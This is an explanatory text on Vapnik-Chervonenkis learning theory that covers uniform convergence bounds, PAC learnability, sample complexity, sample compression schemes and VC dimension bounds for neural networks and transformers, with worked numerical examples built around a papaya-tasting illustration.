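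The bound is useful only if the exponential term is small enough to offset Π(2m). Take a linear classifier on 10 features, which has d = 11, with m = 10,000 and ε = 0.28. Π(2m) is at most about 4 × 10^40 and the exponential term is about 3 × 10^−43, so the bound, which is four times their product, is about 0.05. As m grows, the exponential term shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so for any ε the probability of a misleading classifier goes to zero. For lookup tables, Π(2m) is 4^m, which grows faster than the exponential term shrinks even with ε = 1, as expected for a class without uniform convergence.

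The same bound, applied to one-sided thresholds, gives Glivenko's theorem, a classical result in statistics. For a single softness value a, the law of large numbers implies that the share of sampled papayas softer than a approaches the true share. Glivenko's theorem is the stronger result that the two shares approach each other for all values of a at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis derive it from Π(m) = m + 1, and the same argument works for half-spaces in any number of dimensions.

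### The later form, with numbers

To turn the 1971 bound into a margin, set the right-hand side equal to δ, replace Π(2m) with (2em/d)^d and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class then satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ √( 8·( d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / m )

Vapnik later improved the constants. Burges gives the version that most textbooks and tutorials now use, and credits it to a 1995 book by Vapnik:

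true error ≤ training error + √( ( d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / m )

The term d(ln(2m/d) + 1) is the logarithm of the upper bound on the number of labellings of 2m points, and it replaces the ln|H| in the bound for finite classes. The term ln(4/δ) grows as the required confidence, 1 − δ, increases. Both terms are divided by m, the number of training examples.

Two changes to the proof account for the missing factor of 8. The 1971 argument requires the ghost sample's error to be within ε/2 of the true error, which leaves a gap of only ε/2 between the two samples. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, instead require the ghost sample's error to be at least as large as the true error, which happens with probability above 1/4 unless the true error is tiny. The two samples then differ by the full ε, and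 the exponent is four times larger. The remaining factor of 2 comes from a sharper tail bound for the random split of the combined sample. Because the training sample is half of the combined sample, drawn without replacement, its error rate varies less than that of m independent draws. A careful version of this argument adds a term of about 1/m, which the usual formula leaves out and which is too small to change the values below.

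For a linear classifier on 10 features, with δ = 0.05, the two versions give these limits on the gap:

| Training examples (m) | Later form | 1971 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.10 |

If such a classifier gets 4% of 10,000 training examples wrong, the later form of the bound limits its true error to about 14%, with 95% confidence. With the 1971 constants, the limit is 32%. Ten times as much data shrinks the margin added to the training error by a factor of about 2.8, a little less than √10, because the logarithm grows with m.

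Almost all of the margin comes from the size of the class. At m = 10,000, the labelling term is 93.6 and the confidence term is 4.4, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% moves the margin only from 9.9 to 10.1 points. For the same reason, it matters little that Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* has −ln δ where later versions have ln(4/δ). Constants outside the square root matter more. Franc's lecture slides, *VC dimension* (2026), use a factor of 4 where the 1971 constants need only √8, or about 2.8. The slides' bound is valid, but with 1,000 examples in the setting above it gives a margin of 1.08, which places no limit on the true error because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

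With 10,000 examples, the later form of the bound with d = 3 gives a margin of 5.8 points for all straight lines in the plane at once. The earlier method, which counted the lines that a computer can store, gave 8.3 points for 64-bit numbers and 5.9 points for 32-bit numbers.

Burges also tried to violate the bound with a classifier designed to generalise as badly as possible. The classifier stores the labels of k training examples in a notebook and gives every other example the same label. Its VC dimension is k, and its true error is one half because half of all examples are "yes". With 10,000 training examples and room for 1,000 of them, it gets those 1,000 right and about half of the rest, so its training error is about 45%. The gap is 5 points, while the bound allows 63. The bound holds for every size of notebook.

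### What the guarantee covers

The 95% refers to the draw of the training sample. On at least 95% of samples, the margin holds for every classifier in the class at once, and on the remaining samples it may fail for one or more of them. As with finite classes, the learner has to fix the class before seeing the data but may then choose a classifier by any method. The margin is the same for a carefully fitted line and one drawn by hand after looking at the chart.

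Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, concludes that any analysis of whether ERM converges has to consider the worst case over the whole class, even though the learner will use only one classifier. This follows from what he calls the key theorem of the theory. Leaving aside trivial cases, ERM's true error and training error both approach the lowest true error in the class as data accumulate if and only if one-sided uniform convergence holds, which means that the largest amount by which true error exceeds training error, over the whole class, goes to zero. If it does not, ERM can keep picking classifiers whose training error is well below their true error.

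The guarantee also holds for every data source. The formula contains no term for the distribution of papayas, and the labels may be noisy, meaning that two papayas with the same description can differ in taste. But the source must stay the same. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) explains that this means a kind of example that is rare in training must also be rare when the classifier is in use.

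The bound has to hold for every source, so it can't be tighter for an easy one. Suppose a market sells papayas with only 50 different combinations of colour and softness. Lookup tables have infinite VC dimension over the whole chart, but on this market they can produce at most 2^50 labellings, however many fruits the newcomer tastes. With enough data, the newcomer will have seen every combination many times, and every table's training error will be close to its true error.

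Whether uniform convergence holds for a given source depends on how many labellings the class produces on a random sample of m examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that it holds if and only if the average base-2 logarithm of this number, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. On the market it does, because the logarithm never exceeds 50. On an island where no two papayas are exactly alike, lookup tables produce all 2^m labellings, so the logarithm is m and the ratio stays at 1. A learner who knows nothing about the source can't compute the average, so the growth function instead uses the largest number of labellings on any sample of m examples.

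### A faster rate when training error is near zero

The margins in the table are the same whether the training error is 0% or 40%, although low error rates are easier to estimate. With 10,000 examples, the observed error rate of a fixed classifier typically varies from sample to sample by about 0.5 percentage points if its true error is 50%, but by about 0.1 points if its true error is 1%. Vapnik points out that classifiers with a true error near one half, which nobody wants to use, are likely to determine the worst-case margin.

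His remedy is to divide the gap by the square root of the true error before bounding it. This puts good and bad classifiers on a similar footing, and the result is known as a relative deviation bound. Let A be the quantity under the square root in the later form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + 2A·( 1 + √(1 + training error/A) )

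If the training error is zero, the margin is 4A instead of √A. (The text of Vapnik's paper gives 2A for this case, but the paper's formula gives 4A.) A shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, so ten times as much data makes this margin almost ten times smaller. For the linear classifier on 10 features, the margin is 3.9 points with 10,000 examples and 0.5 points with 100,000. The later form gives 9.9 and 3.5 points.

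The basket of papayas shows why the bound shrinks faster when a classifier has no training errors. Suppose such a classifier makes k errors among the 2m fruits. All k must then have landed in the ghost pile, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 2^k. If the classifier's true error is ε, then k is typically about εm. The chance of being fooled therefore falls exponentially in εm, rather than in ε²m as in the general bound, which makes a large difference when ε is small.

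The faster bound also holds when the training error is above zero. With 100,000 examples and a training error of 1%, it limits the true error to 2.0%, while the later form limits it to 4.5%. But the faster bound has larger constants, and with 1,000 examples and no training errors it gives a margin of 29 points, slightly worse than the 27 points in the table. With 100,000 examples, it is the tighter of the two until the training error reaches about 21%. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) describes another way to use such a bound. Multiplying the training error by a fixed factor slightly above 1 makes the rest of the margin shrink at the fast rate, whatever the training error is.

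### Removing the logarithm

Apart from constants, the later form shrinks like √((d/m)·ln(m/d)). Statisticians have also proved that no bound of this general kind can shrink faster than √(d/m). Later proofs show that the extra logarithm comes from the method used to prove the bound.

The union bound counts the failure probability of every labelling in full, even when two labellings of the 2m points differ at only one point. Richard Dudley's chaining technique reduces this double counting. It first bounds the gap for a few widely spaced labellings, then bounds the small corrections that lead from these to their neighbours, and continues in ever finer steps. Because the corrections vary little, they add little to the total bound. Bounds proved this way shrink like √(d/m), which matches the lower bounds.

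In practice, the constants that chaining introduces loosen the bound more than the logarithm does. For d = 11 and m = 10,000, the factor ln(2m/d) + 1 is 8.5, so removing it without changing anything else would shrink the margin by a factor of about 2.9 at most. Leboeuf and colleagues compared a well-known chaining bound by Gábor Lugosi with Vapnik's and found that Lugosi's is tighter only when m is at least about 10^335 times d. As a compromise, *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* applies a single step of chaining to relative bounds. This leaves a log(log m) term, which grows so slowly that it behaves like a constant.

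Leboeuf and colleagues keep the logarithm but improve the other steps. They use the exact probabilities for the random deal instead of an exponential bound on them. Because nobody has to collect the ghost sample, they also let its size differ from the training sample's and choose the size that gives the lowest bound. In their numerical comparisons, their bound is tighter than the other VC bounds at all realistic sample sizes and almost always below 100%, even with as few as 100 examples.

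## Finite VC dimension as the condition for learning, and how many examples it takes

The bounds so far show that a finite VC dimension is enough for ERM to work. For yes/no classification it is also necessary, because no method can learn a class of infinite dimension. Proving this takes a separate argument, which also shows how many examples are needed to learn a class of dimension d.

### The equivalence

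The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984. A class is PAC learnable if some method can, for every ε and δ above zero, come within ε of the lowest true error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples that depends on ε and δ but not on the data source. The method doesn't have to be ERM, and it may return a classifier from outside the class. The definition used here sets no limit on computing time.

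For a class of yes/no classifiers, three conditions are equivalent, apart from some technical assumptions about measurability:

1. The VC dimension is finite.
2. Uniform convergence holds, at a rate that is the same for every source.
3. The class is PAC learnable.

The 1971 bound shows that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, meaning that with enough examples, every classifier's training error is probably within ε of its true error. Uniform convergence in turn implies PAC learnability, because empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then comes within 2ε of the lowest true error in the class. To complete the equivalence, we must also show that every PAC learnable class has finite VC dimension. Blumer and colleagues published the equivalence of learnability and finite dimension in 1989.

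It follows that if any method can learn a class, ERM can too, and that lookup tables, sine classifiers and convex polygons with no limit on the number of corners are not PAC learnable.

### Guessing the unseen half

Suppose a class shatters a set of 20 papaya descriptions, and a market sells these 20 kinds equally often. Boris tosses a fair coin for each kind to decide whether it is tasty. Because the class shatters the set, some classifier in it matches his labels exactly, so the lowest true error in the class is zero. The newcomer tastes ten papayas and then produces a classifier by any method.

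Ten papayas cover at most ten of the 20 kinds. For every other kind, Boris's coin is independent of everything the newcomer has tasted, so any answer is wrong with probability 1/2. These kinds make up at least half of the market, so the expected true error is at least 1/4. It is about 30%, because the ten papayas usually include repeats, which leaves about 60% of the market untasted.

This is an average over Boris's coin tosses, so for every method, at least one fixed labelling gives an expected true error of at least 1/4. A guarantee concerns the probability of a large error, which we can bound using this expected error. If p is the probability that the true error is above 1/8, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since it is also at least 1/4, p is at least 1/7. This is more than 10%, so with ten examples no method can guarantee a true error of at most 1/8 with 90% confidence.

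The same argument works with m examples and 2m shattered points. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters a set of 2m points for every m, so no number of examples is enough and the class is not PAC learnable. Textbooks call this result a no-free-lunch theorem.

### How many examples a finite dimension requires

For a finite d, the required number of examples has the following order in the two standard settings. All entries leave out constant factors.

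| Setting | Any method needs | ERM needs at most | Best known method needs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realisable | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

The lower bound in the realisable setting has two parts. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, credits the part that depends on d to a 1989 paper by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant, who showed that any method needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. The guessing argument gives this bound if one of the d shattered points has probability 1 − 8ε and the other d − 1, the rare points, share the remaining 8ε equally. Among (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, only (d − 1)/4 on average are rare points, so on average at least three quarters of the rare points, with a total probability of at least 6ε, do not appear in the sample.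 Guessing gets half of these wrong on average, so the expected true error is at least 3ε. Errors on the rare points can't add up to more than 8ε, so the true error exceeds the target of ε with probability at least 2/7.

The other part, ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ), comes from Blumer and colleagues. If one kind of papaya has probability ε, a sample of m papayas misses it with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the learner has to guess its label, and Boris can choose the opposite one. To keep the probability of a miss below δ, the sample needs about ln(1/δ)/ε examples, whatever the VC dimension.

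Linear rules that use 1,000 measurements have d = 1,001. If some such rule makes no errors, the lower bound for reaching a true error of at most 5% with 99% confidence is 625 examples. The faster bound from the last section, for classifiers with no training errors, guarantees that ERM achieves this with about 655,000 examples. That is about 1,000 times as many, with a factor of about 8 coming from the logarithm and about 130 from the constants. The theory therefore determines how the sample size grows with d and 1/ε much more precisely than the sample size itself.

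### Why ERM can need an extra logarithm

A proper learner, such as ERM, always returns a classifier from the class. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, notes that for some classes every proper learner needs the extra factor of ln(1/ε) in the number of examples.

A small example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose there are 101 kinds of papaya and the newcomer knows that exactly one is tasty. The class then contains 101 classifiers, each of which names one kind as tasty, and its VC dimension is 1. The market doesn't stock the tasty kind and sells the other 100 equally often. A proper learner has to name some kind as tasty, and it can only rule out the kinds it has tasted. While any kind in the market remains untasted, there is at least an even chance that the learner names such a kind, which gives it a true error of 1%. Tasting all 100 kinds takes about 519 papayas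 on average. In general, collecting N equally common kinds takes about N·ln N draws, which is about (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) when N is close to 1/ε.

The classifier "no papaya is tasty" would have zero true error at this market, but it is not in the class. A majority vote can still produce it. If three proper learners train on separate samples and each returns a different kind as the tasty one, the majority vote is "not tasty" for every kind.

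Voting also removes the logarithm for every other class of finite dimension. The argument, which goes back to Hans Simon, starts with two classifiers that make no errors on their own training data. Suppose the second was trained on a batch of papayas that the first was not. If the first has a substantial true error, it is wrong about many fruits in the batch. Those fruits are a random sample of all the fruits the first gets wrong, and the second is right about every fruit in that sample. The ordinary bound for ERM, applied to this sample, shows that the second is rarely wrong where the first is wrong. Voting therefore helps, because a majority can be wrong only where many of its members are wrong together.

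Hanneke used this argument to reach the optimal order, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2016. His method splits the data into four parts and runs itself three times on the first part. Each run also trains all its classifiers on two of the other three parts, leaving out a different one each time. The splitting repeats until the parts are tiny, which turns m examples into about m^0.79 overlapping training sets, or 59,049 for about a million examples. The final classifier is a majority vote of the classifiers trained on these sets.

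Larsen proved that bagging, a much older and simpler method that Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, is also optimal. In bagging, each voter trains on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the training set. Larsen's theorem requires 18·ln(2m/δ) voters, which is about 345 for a million examples and δ = 0.01. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that even three voters are enough. Their learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one classifier without errors on each and takes the majority vote. These theorems leave the constant in front of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε unspecified or large, so they do not give a usefully smaller number than the 655,000 in the example.

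### The agnostic setting

When no classifier in the class is free of errors, the number of examples needed rises from order 1/ε to order 1/ε². Suppose that papayas of the same kind can differ in taste, and that for each of d shattered kinds the share of tasty fruits is either 55% or 45%. The best classifier in the class gives each kind its more common label. To find that label with 95% confidence, the newcomer has to taste about 270 fruits of the kind. Halving the gap between the shares, to 52.5% and 47.5%, would make that number about four times as large. With d kinds to decide, the total is of order d/ε².

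Voting is not necessary for ERM here. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, trace this to chaining, in particular to Michel Talagrand's 1994 bounds.

They ask whether fewer examples are enough when the labels are not noisy, so that papayas with the same description always taste the same, but the true rule is still outside the class. The answer depends on K, the largest number of points on which two classifiers in the class can disagree. If K is infinite, as for straight lines, the number of examples needed is still of order 1/ε². If K is finite, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d and δ. The method that achieves this combines ERM with a lookup table, which supplies the stored label whenever a new example matches an old one.

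### Sample compression

In 1986, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found another way to guarantee that a fitted classifier generalises. Suppose a rectangle separates the tasty papayas from the bad ones, and the newcomer draws the smallest rectangle around the tasty papayas in the sample. At most four papayas determine this rectangle, those furthest to the left, right, top and bottom. Someone else could redraw it from these papayas alone and recover every label in the sample.

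A sample compression scheme of size k for a class consists of two rules. The first selects at most k examples from any sample that some classifier in the class labels correctly. The second turns the selected examples into a classifier that makes no errors on the full sample. A scheme may also store a few extra bits, which count towards its size.

To see why compression implies generalisation, pick four positions in the sample before looking at the data, say the 3rd, 10th, 57th and 200th papayas. The rectangle around the tasty ones among these four does not depend on the other m − 4 papayas, which therefore serve as a test set for it. If its true error is above ε, it gets them all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−4). The newcomer's rectangle comes from one of C(m, 4) choices of positions, so the union bound gives

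P( the smallest rectangle has true error above ε ) ≤ C(m, 4)·(1 − ε)^(m−4)

With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side falls below 1% at m = 520. The faster VC bound, with d = 4, requires about 3,200 examples for the same guarantee, but it covers every rectangle that makes no training errors, while the compression bound covers only the smallest one. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) gives a general formula for compression schemes, 8·(k·log₂(2/ε) + log₂(1/δ))/ε, which comes to about 4,470 examples here. Most of the difference from 520 comes from simplifications made to keep the formula short.

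The union bound here is over sets of examples, not classifiers, so it works for infinite classes. Four papayas can specify any of infinitely many rectangles, depending on where they lie, whereas a description with a limited number of bits can specify only finitely many.

### Does every learnable class have a small compression scheme?

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to d is enough. Early schemes for general classes stored about d·ln m examples, so their size grew with the sample size m.

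Moran and Yehudayoff gave the first scheme whose size depends only on d, though it grows exponentially, as 2 to the power of some constant times d, written 2^O(d). However we weight the training examples, some classifier trained on about d of them is right on at least two thirds of the total weight. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a mixture of these classifiers in which at least two thirds of the vote is correct on every training example. A short list of classifiers drawn at random from the mixture still has a correct majority on every training example, and the scheme stores the few examples used to train each classifier on the list. The length of the list depends on the VC dimension of the dual class, in which papayas and classifiers swap roles, and this dimension can be exponential in d.

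Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced the size to O(d²·log² d) in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (November 2026). Their scheme also ends in a vote but needs fewer stored papayas to identify the voters. The compressor and reconstructor share an order of all classifiers in the class, fixed before any data arrive. The compressor then stores some papayas without their labels. For each labelling of these papayas that the class can produce, the first classifier in the order with that labelling becomes a candidate. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, n stored papayas give at most (n + 1)^d candidates. About d·log d further papayas, stored with their labels, are enough to fix the weight of each candidate's vote.

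Cogentic, a system that coordinates several AI agents, found this proof autonomously, in this case using Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon. It received the conjecture without hints about how to approach it. Its first scheme was about d¹⁶ in size, which it then reduced to about d⁶, d³ and finally d²·log² d. The total cost was about $344. The human authors simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

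The result concerns how the number of stored examples grows with d, and its constants are very large. The proof as written allows for more than 500 million times d² stored examples. Even without the constants, such a scheme gives a sample bound of order d²/ε, up to logarithms, which is weaker than the direct bound of d/ε.

The conjecture that O(d) stored examples are always enough is still open. Some classes need at least d, and nobody has found a class of yes/no classifiers that needs more. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a proof would show that d determines both how many examples a learner must see and how many of them it must keep.

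The weighted vote in the new scheme can lie outside the class, unlike the redrawn rectangle in the earlier example. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension d has a proper scheme, meaning one whose output always belongs to the class. Its size is 2^O(d), and a near-quadratic size has not yet been proved for proper schemes.

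Cai and colleagues set out which dimensions replace the VC dimension when there are more than two labels. The Natarajan dimension determines whether a class is learnable if the number of labels is finite, and the Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz dimension does so for any number of labels. The graph dimension determines whether uniform convergence holds.

### What infinite dimension does not rule out

The guessing argument uses a different market for each sample size. A newcomer who tastes ten papayas faces a market with 20 kinds, and one who tastes 100 faces a market with 200. If the number of kinds stays at 20, even a lookup table eventually succeeds, as it did at the market with 50 combinations of colour and softness.

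In practice the source usually stays the same while the learner collects more data. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues therefore study a weaker requirement in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), which is that for each source the expected true error goes to zero as m grows, at a speed that may depend on the source. In the realisable setting every class is learnable in this sense, including the class of practically all functions.

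Nearest-neighbour rules are the classic example of a method that achieves this. They give each new example the majority label of its k nearest training examples, where k grows with m but more slowly than m. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that, for every source in a space with finitely many coordinates, their true error approaches the lowest that any function can reach, even if the labels are noisy.

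But no single rate holds for all sources. For any method and any rate, however slow, there is a source on which the method's expected error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. Someone who uses nearest neighbours can therefore rely on the error falling eventually, but cannot say in advance how many examples they will need to reach a true error of 5%.

Bousquet and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes, only three universal rates are possible in the realisable setting. For some classes, such as finite ones, the error on each source can fall exponentially in m. For others, such as one-sided thresholds, it can fall like 1/m. The rest, such as the class of all functions, require arbitrarily slow rates.

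The VC dimension does not determine which of the three rates a class has. Suppose papayas come in numbered crates, with k kinds in crate k. Each classifier labels some kinds in a single crate "tasty" and everything else "not tasty". The class shatters the contents of every crate, so its VC dimension is infinite. But the newcomer can answer "not tasty" until the first tasty papaya turns up, which reveals the crate, and then memorise the kinds in it. The error of this method falls exponentially on every source. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, but their universal rate is 1/m, which is slower.

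A different game between Anna and Boris separates the exponential rate from the slower ones. Anna places one point at a time, and Boris labels it immediately. Given the labels so far, each new point must be one that the class could still label either way. A class has an exponential rate if Anna has no strategy for continuing forever whatever Boris answers. With thresholds, she can continue forever by always placing the next point in the gap between the highest "yes" and the lowest "no". She has no such strategy with the crates, because once Boris answers "tasty", only the other kinds in that crate are left.

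## How large the VC dimension is for neural networks and transformers, and how hard it is to compute

The sample sizes in the last section all depend on the VC dimension d, so to use them you need a value of d for your class. For lines and rectangles, a short proof gives the exact value. Nobody has exact values for neural networks of practical size, but for several common types there are upper and lower bounds that differ by little more than a constant factor.

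A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the total. The number of weights, W, includes these constants. The network outputs "yes" if the last unit's output is positive. The hypothesis class for a given arrangement of units contains every classifier the arrangement can produce as the weights vary.

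### Counting regions in the space of weights

To bound the number of labellings, we can fix the papayas and vary the weights. For the one-sided softness thresholds, ten papayas divide the possible values of a into 11 intervals, one for each labelling. A line classifier has three weights, which are the coordinates of a point in space. For each papaya, the weights that give it a score of exactly zero form a plane through the origin. Ten such planes divide the space into at most 92 regions, which is also the largest number of labellings that lines can produce on ten points.

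In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) apply this method one layer at a time. They focus mainly on the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

1. The input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of a papaya's measurements. The measurements are fixed, so this sum is linear in the weights. With m papayas and k units there are mk such sums, and the places where one of them is zero cut the space of weights into regions. Within a region, each unit is either on or off for each papaya.
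2. Within a region, the output of a first-layer unit is therefore either zero or a fixed linear function of the weights. The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, which gives polynomials of degree 2. The places where they are zero cut each region into smaller ones.
3. Every further layer raises the degree by one and cuts the regions again. In each final region, the network's output for each papaya is a single polynomial in the weights, and its sign is the label.

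An improved form of a 1968 theorem by Hugh Warren limits the number of regions. It shows that s polynomials of degree at most D in v variables, with v no larger than s, can produce at most 2(2esD/v)^v combinations of signs. Multiplying these limits over the layers gives

Π(m) ≤ product over layers i of 2·(2e·m·kᵢ·i / Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ)

where kᵢ is the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ is the number of weights in layers 1 to i. To shatter m points, the class needs 2^m labellings. The right-hand side grows only like a power of m, and the exponent, the sum of all the Wᵢ, is at most WL. This limits m to order WL·log W.

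For example, a network with two inputs (colour and softness), three ReLU units and one output unit has 13 weights, with W₁ = 9 and W₂ = 13. For m = 170 points, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2^169.4 labellings. This is less than 2^170, so the VC dimension d is at most 169. The real value is probably much smaller, because Warren's theorem covers the worst possible arrangement of polynomials.

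### How the activation changes the answer

A sign unit outputs 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is constant within a region, so the degree of the polynomials does not grow from layer to layer, and each layer's totals depend only on that layer's own weights. The exponents then add up to W instead of as much as WL, so d is at most of order W·log W, however many layers the network has.

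| Activation | Some networks reach | No network exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sign units | W·log W | W·log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear | WL·log(W/L) | WL·log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL·log(W/L) | WL² + WL·log W, and also WU |
| Sigmoid | W² | W²U² |

U is the number of units, and all entries leave out constant factors. The middle column describes the arrangement of W weights in L layers that gives the highest dimension, and another network of the same size may have a much lower one. For ReLU networks, the upper limit is lower when most of the weights are near the output, because those weights affect the polynomials of fewer layers.

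For a ReLU network with W = 60,000 weights and L = 5 layers, WL·log₂(W/L) is 4.1 million and WL·log₂ W is 4.8 million. The theorem by Bartlett and colleagues also gives explicit constants, which limit the VC dimension to at most 3.65 million for a network with 122 inputs, four layers of 122 ReLU units and one output unit (60,147 weights). If the ReLU units are replaced with sign units, the limit is about 960,000.

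Sigmoid units apply the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. The exponential keeps the network's output from being a polynomial on any region, so Warren's theorem does not apply. Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre solved this in 1997 with Askold Khovanskii's theorem about systems of equations that contain exponentials. The theorem bounds the number of separate pieces in the solution set, whose logarithm grows at most like the square of the number of exponentials, apart from smaller terms. The proof considers up to W equations at once, each with up to U exponentials, which gives an upper limit of order W²U² on the VC dimension. For the 60,147-weight network, that is about 9 × 10^14. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag proved that some sigmoid networks reach order W², but the gap between that and the upper limit remains large.

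### Storing many labels in one weight

The VC dimension of a ReLU network can be far above its number of weights, W, because a single weight can hold many labels. Suppose 10,000 growers each sell ten kinds of papaya, and Boris labels each of the 100,000 combinations 0 or 1 however he likes. The network's input has one switch for each grower and one for each kind. Anna gives each grower one weight, whose ten binary digits are the labels of that grower's ten kinds. The first layer picks out the weight of the grower whose switch is on, the next layers split it into digits, and the last layers return the digit for the kind whose switch is on. The construction by Bartlett and colleagues does this with 13 layers and 11,090 weights, so the VC dimension is at least 100,000.

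The sine classifier also stores labels as the digits of a number, but it can reach any digit in one step because the sine wave oscillates without end. A ReLU network's output, as a function of a single number, consists of finitely many straight pieces, and producing more pieces takes more layers or more weights. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can read the last of k binary digits only if k is at most of order L·log(W/L). This explains why depth raises the dimension of ReLU networks, and it means that this method cannot improve the lower limit by more than a constant factor.

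### A cap from the precision of the weights

If a computer stores each weight in b bits, the class contains at most 2^(bW) classifiers. Since d is at most log₂|H|,

d ≤ bW

A network with seven billion 16-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 1.12 × 10^11, the total number of bits in its weights. This bound holds for any activation function and any arrangement of layers, as long as the stored weights determine the network's answers.

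Counting stored classifiers usually gives a tighter upper bound on the VC dimension of a deep network than the theorems do, although for straight lines it gave 192 when the true dimension is 3. For the network with 60,147 weights, the counting bound is 1.9 million with 32-bit weights and 960,000 with 16-bit weights, while the ReLU theorem gives 3.65 million. Ignoring constants, the counting bound is smaller whenever b, the number of bits per weight, is less than L·log₂ W, where L is the number of layers and W the number of weights. That threshold is about 80 for this network. For the sigmoid version, the counting bound is smaller than the theorem's by a factor of several hundred million.

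These limits are large compared with most labelled training sets. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers often use with networks of about 60,000 weights, has 60,000 training images. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs. Language models with seven billion weights may train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 1.12 × 10^11. But tokens from the same document are not independent draws, and predicting the next token is not a yes/no task, so this count can't serve as m in the VC bound.

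### Finite dimension for almost any fixed network

Until recently, each new kind of neural network layer needed its own proof that the VC dimension is finite. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) give one proof that covers nearly all of them in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, using o-minimality, a concept from mathematical logic.

A collection of basic functions gives an o-minimal structure if every set of real numbers that formulas can define with those functions consists of finitely many points and intervals. The formulas may include statements of the form "there is a number such that". Addition, multiplication and the exponential function satisfy this condition. The sine function on the whole number line does not, because it is positive on infinitely many separate intervals. The infinite VC dimension of the sine classifier depends on this property.

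Kratsios and colleagues show that a network has finite VC dimension if all its layers are definable in one o-minimal structure. The result covers the usual activations, convolutions, pooling, normalisation and attention, and it holds for weights of any size. The arrangement of units, the number of layers and the input length must be fixed. Networks that run in a loop are covered only if the number of repetitions has a fixed limit.

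The theorem guarantees that on the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for uniform convergence, but it doesn't give the size of the VC dimension. The constant K depends on the network, and the proof gives no useful value for it. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite VC dimension is too coarse to help choose between standard architectures, because practically all of them have it.

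### Transformers and the length of the input

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work on sequences of n items, such as the tokens of a text. Their main component is attention. For each position, it scores the other positions, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to average the positions' contents. A standard transformer uses softmax, which makes each share proportional to the exponential of the score. Hard attention, a simplified version that theorists often study, gives a share of 1 to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among tied positions.

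A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so W does not have to increase with n, but the VC dimension still can. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove that with hard attention and ReLU units the VC dimension is at most of order LW·log(nW), and that some transformers reach order LW·log(nW/L).

The upper limit again comes from counting regions. The proof has to include the places where two positions have equal scores, as well as those where a ReLU switches on or off. This adds order n³ polynomials for each attention step and each example. Because the number of polynomials is in the base of Warren's formula, not the exponent, n enters the limit only through its logarithm.

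Longer inputs can increase the VC dimension because they have room for longer lists of possible labellings. A sequence with 1,025 positions, for example, can hold a list of all 1,024 ways to label ten items. The weights then only have to direct attention to one entry in the list, and this lookup fixes all ten labels. With about a million positions, one lookup could fix 20. Yang and colleagues repeat such lookups across layers and groups of weights to reach their lower bound.

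For seven billion weights, 32 layers and inputs of 4,096 tokens, LW·log₂(nW) is about 10^13, roughly 90 times the cap for 16-bit weights. Doubling the input length would raise LW·log₂(nW) by only about 2%. Yang and colleagues also study transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. If the training data include all the steps, and the learner picks a transformer that reproduces them, the number of examples required has the same form, with n replaced by the combined length of the input and the steps.

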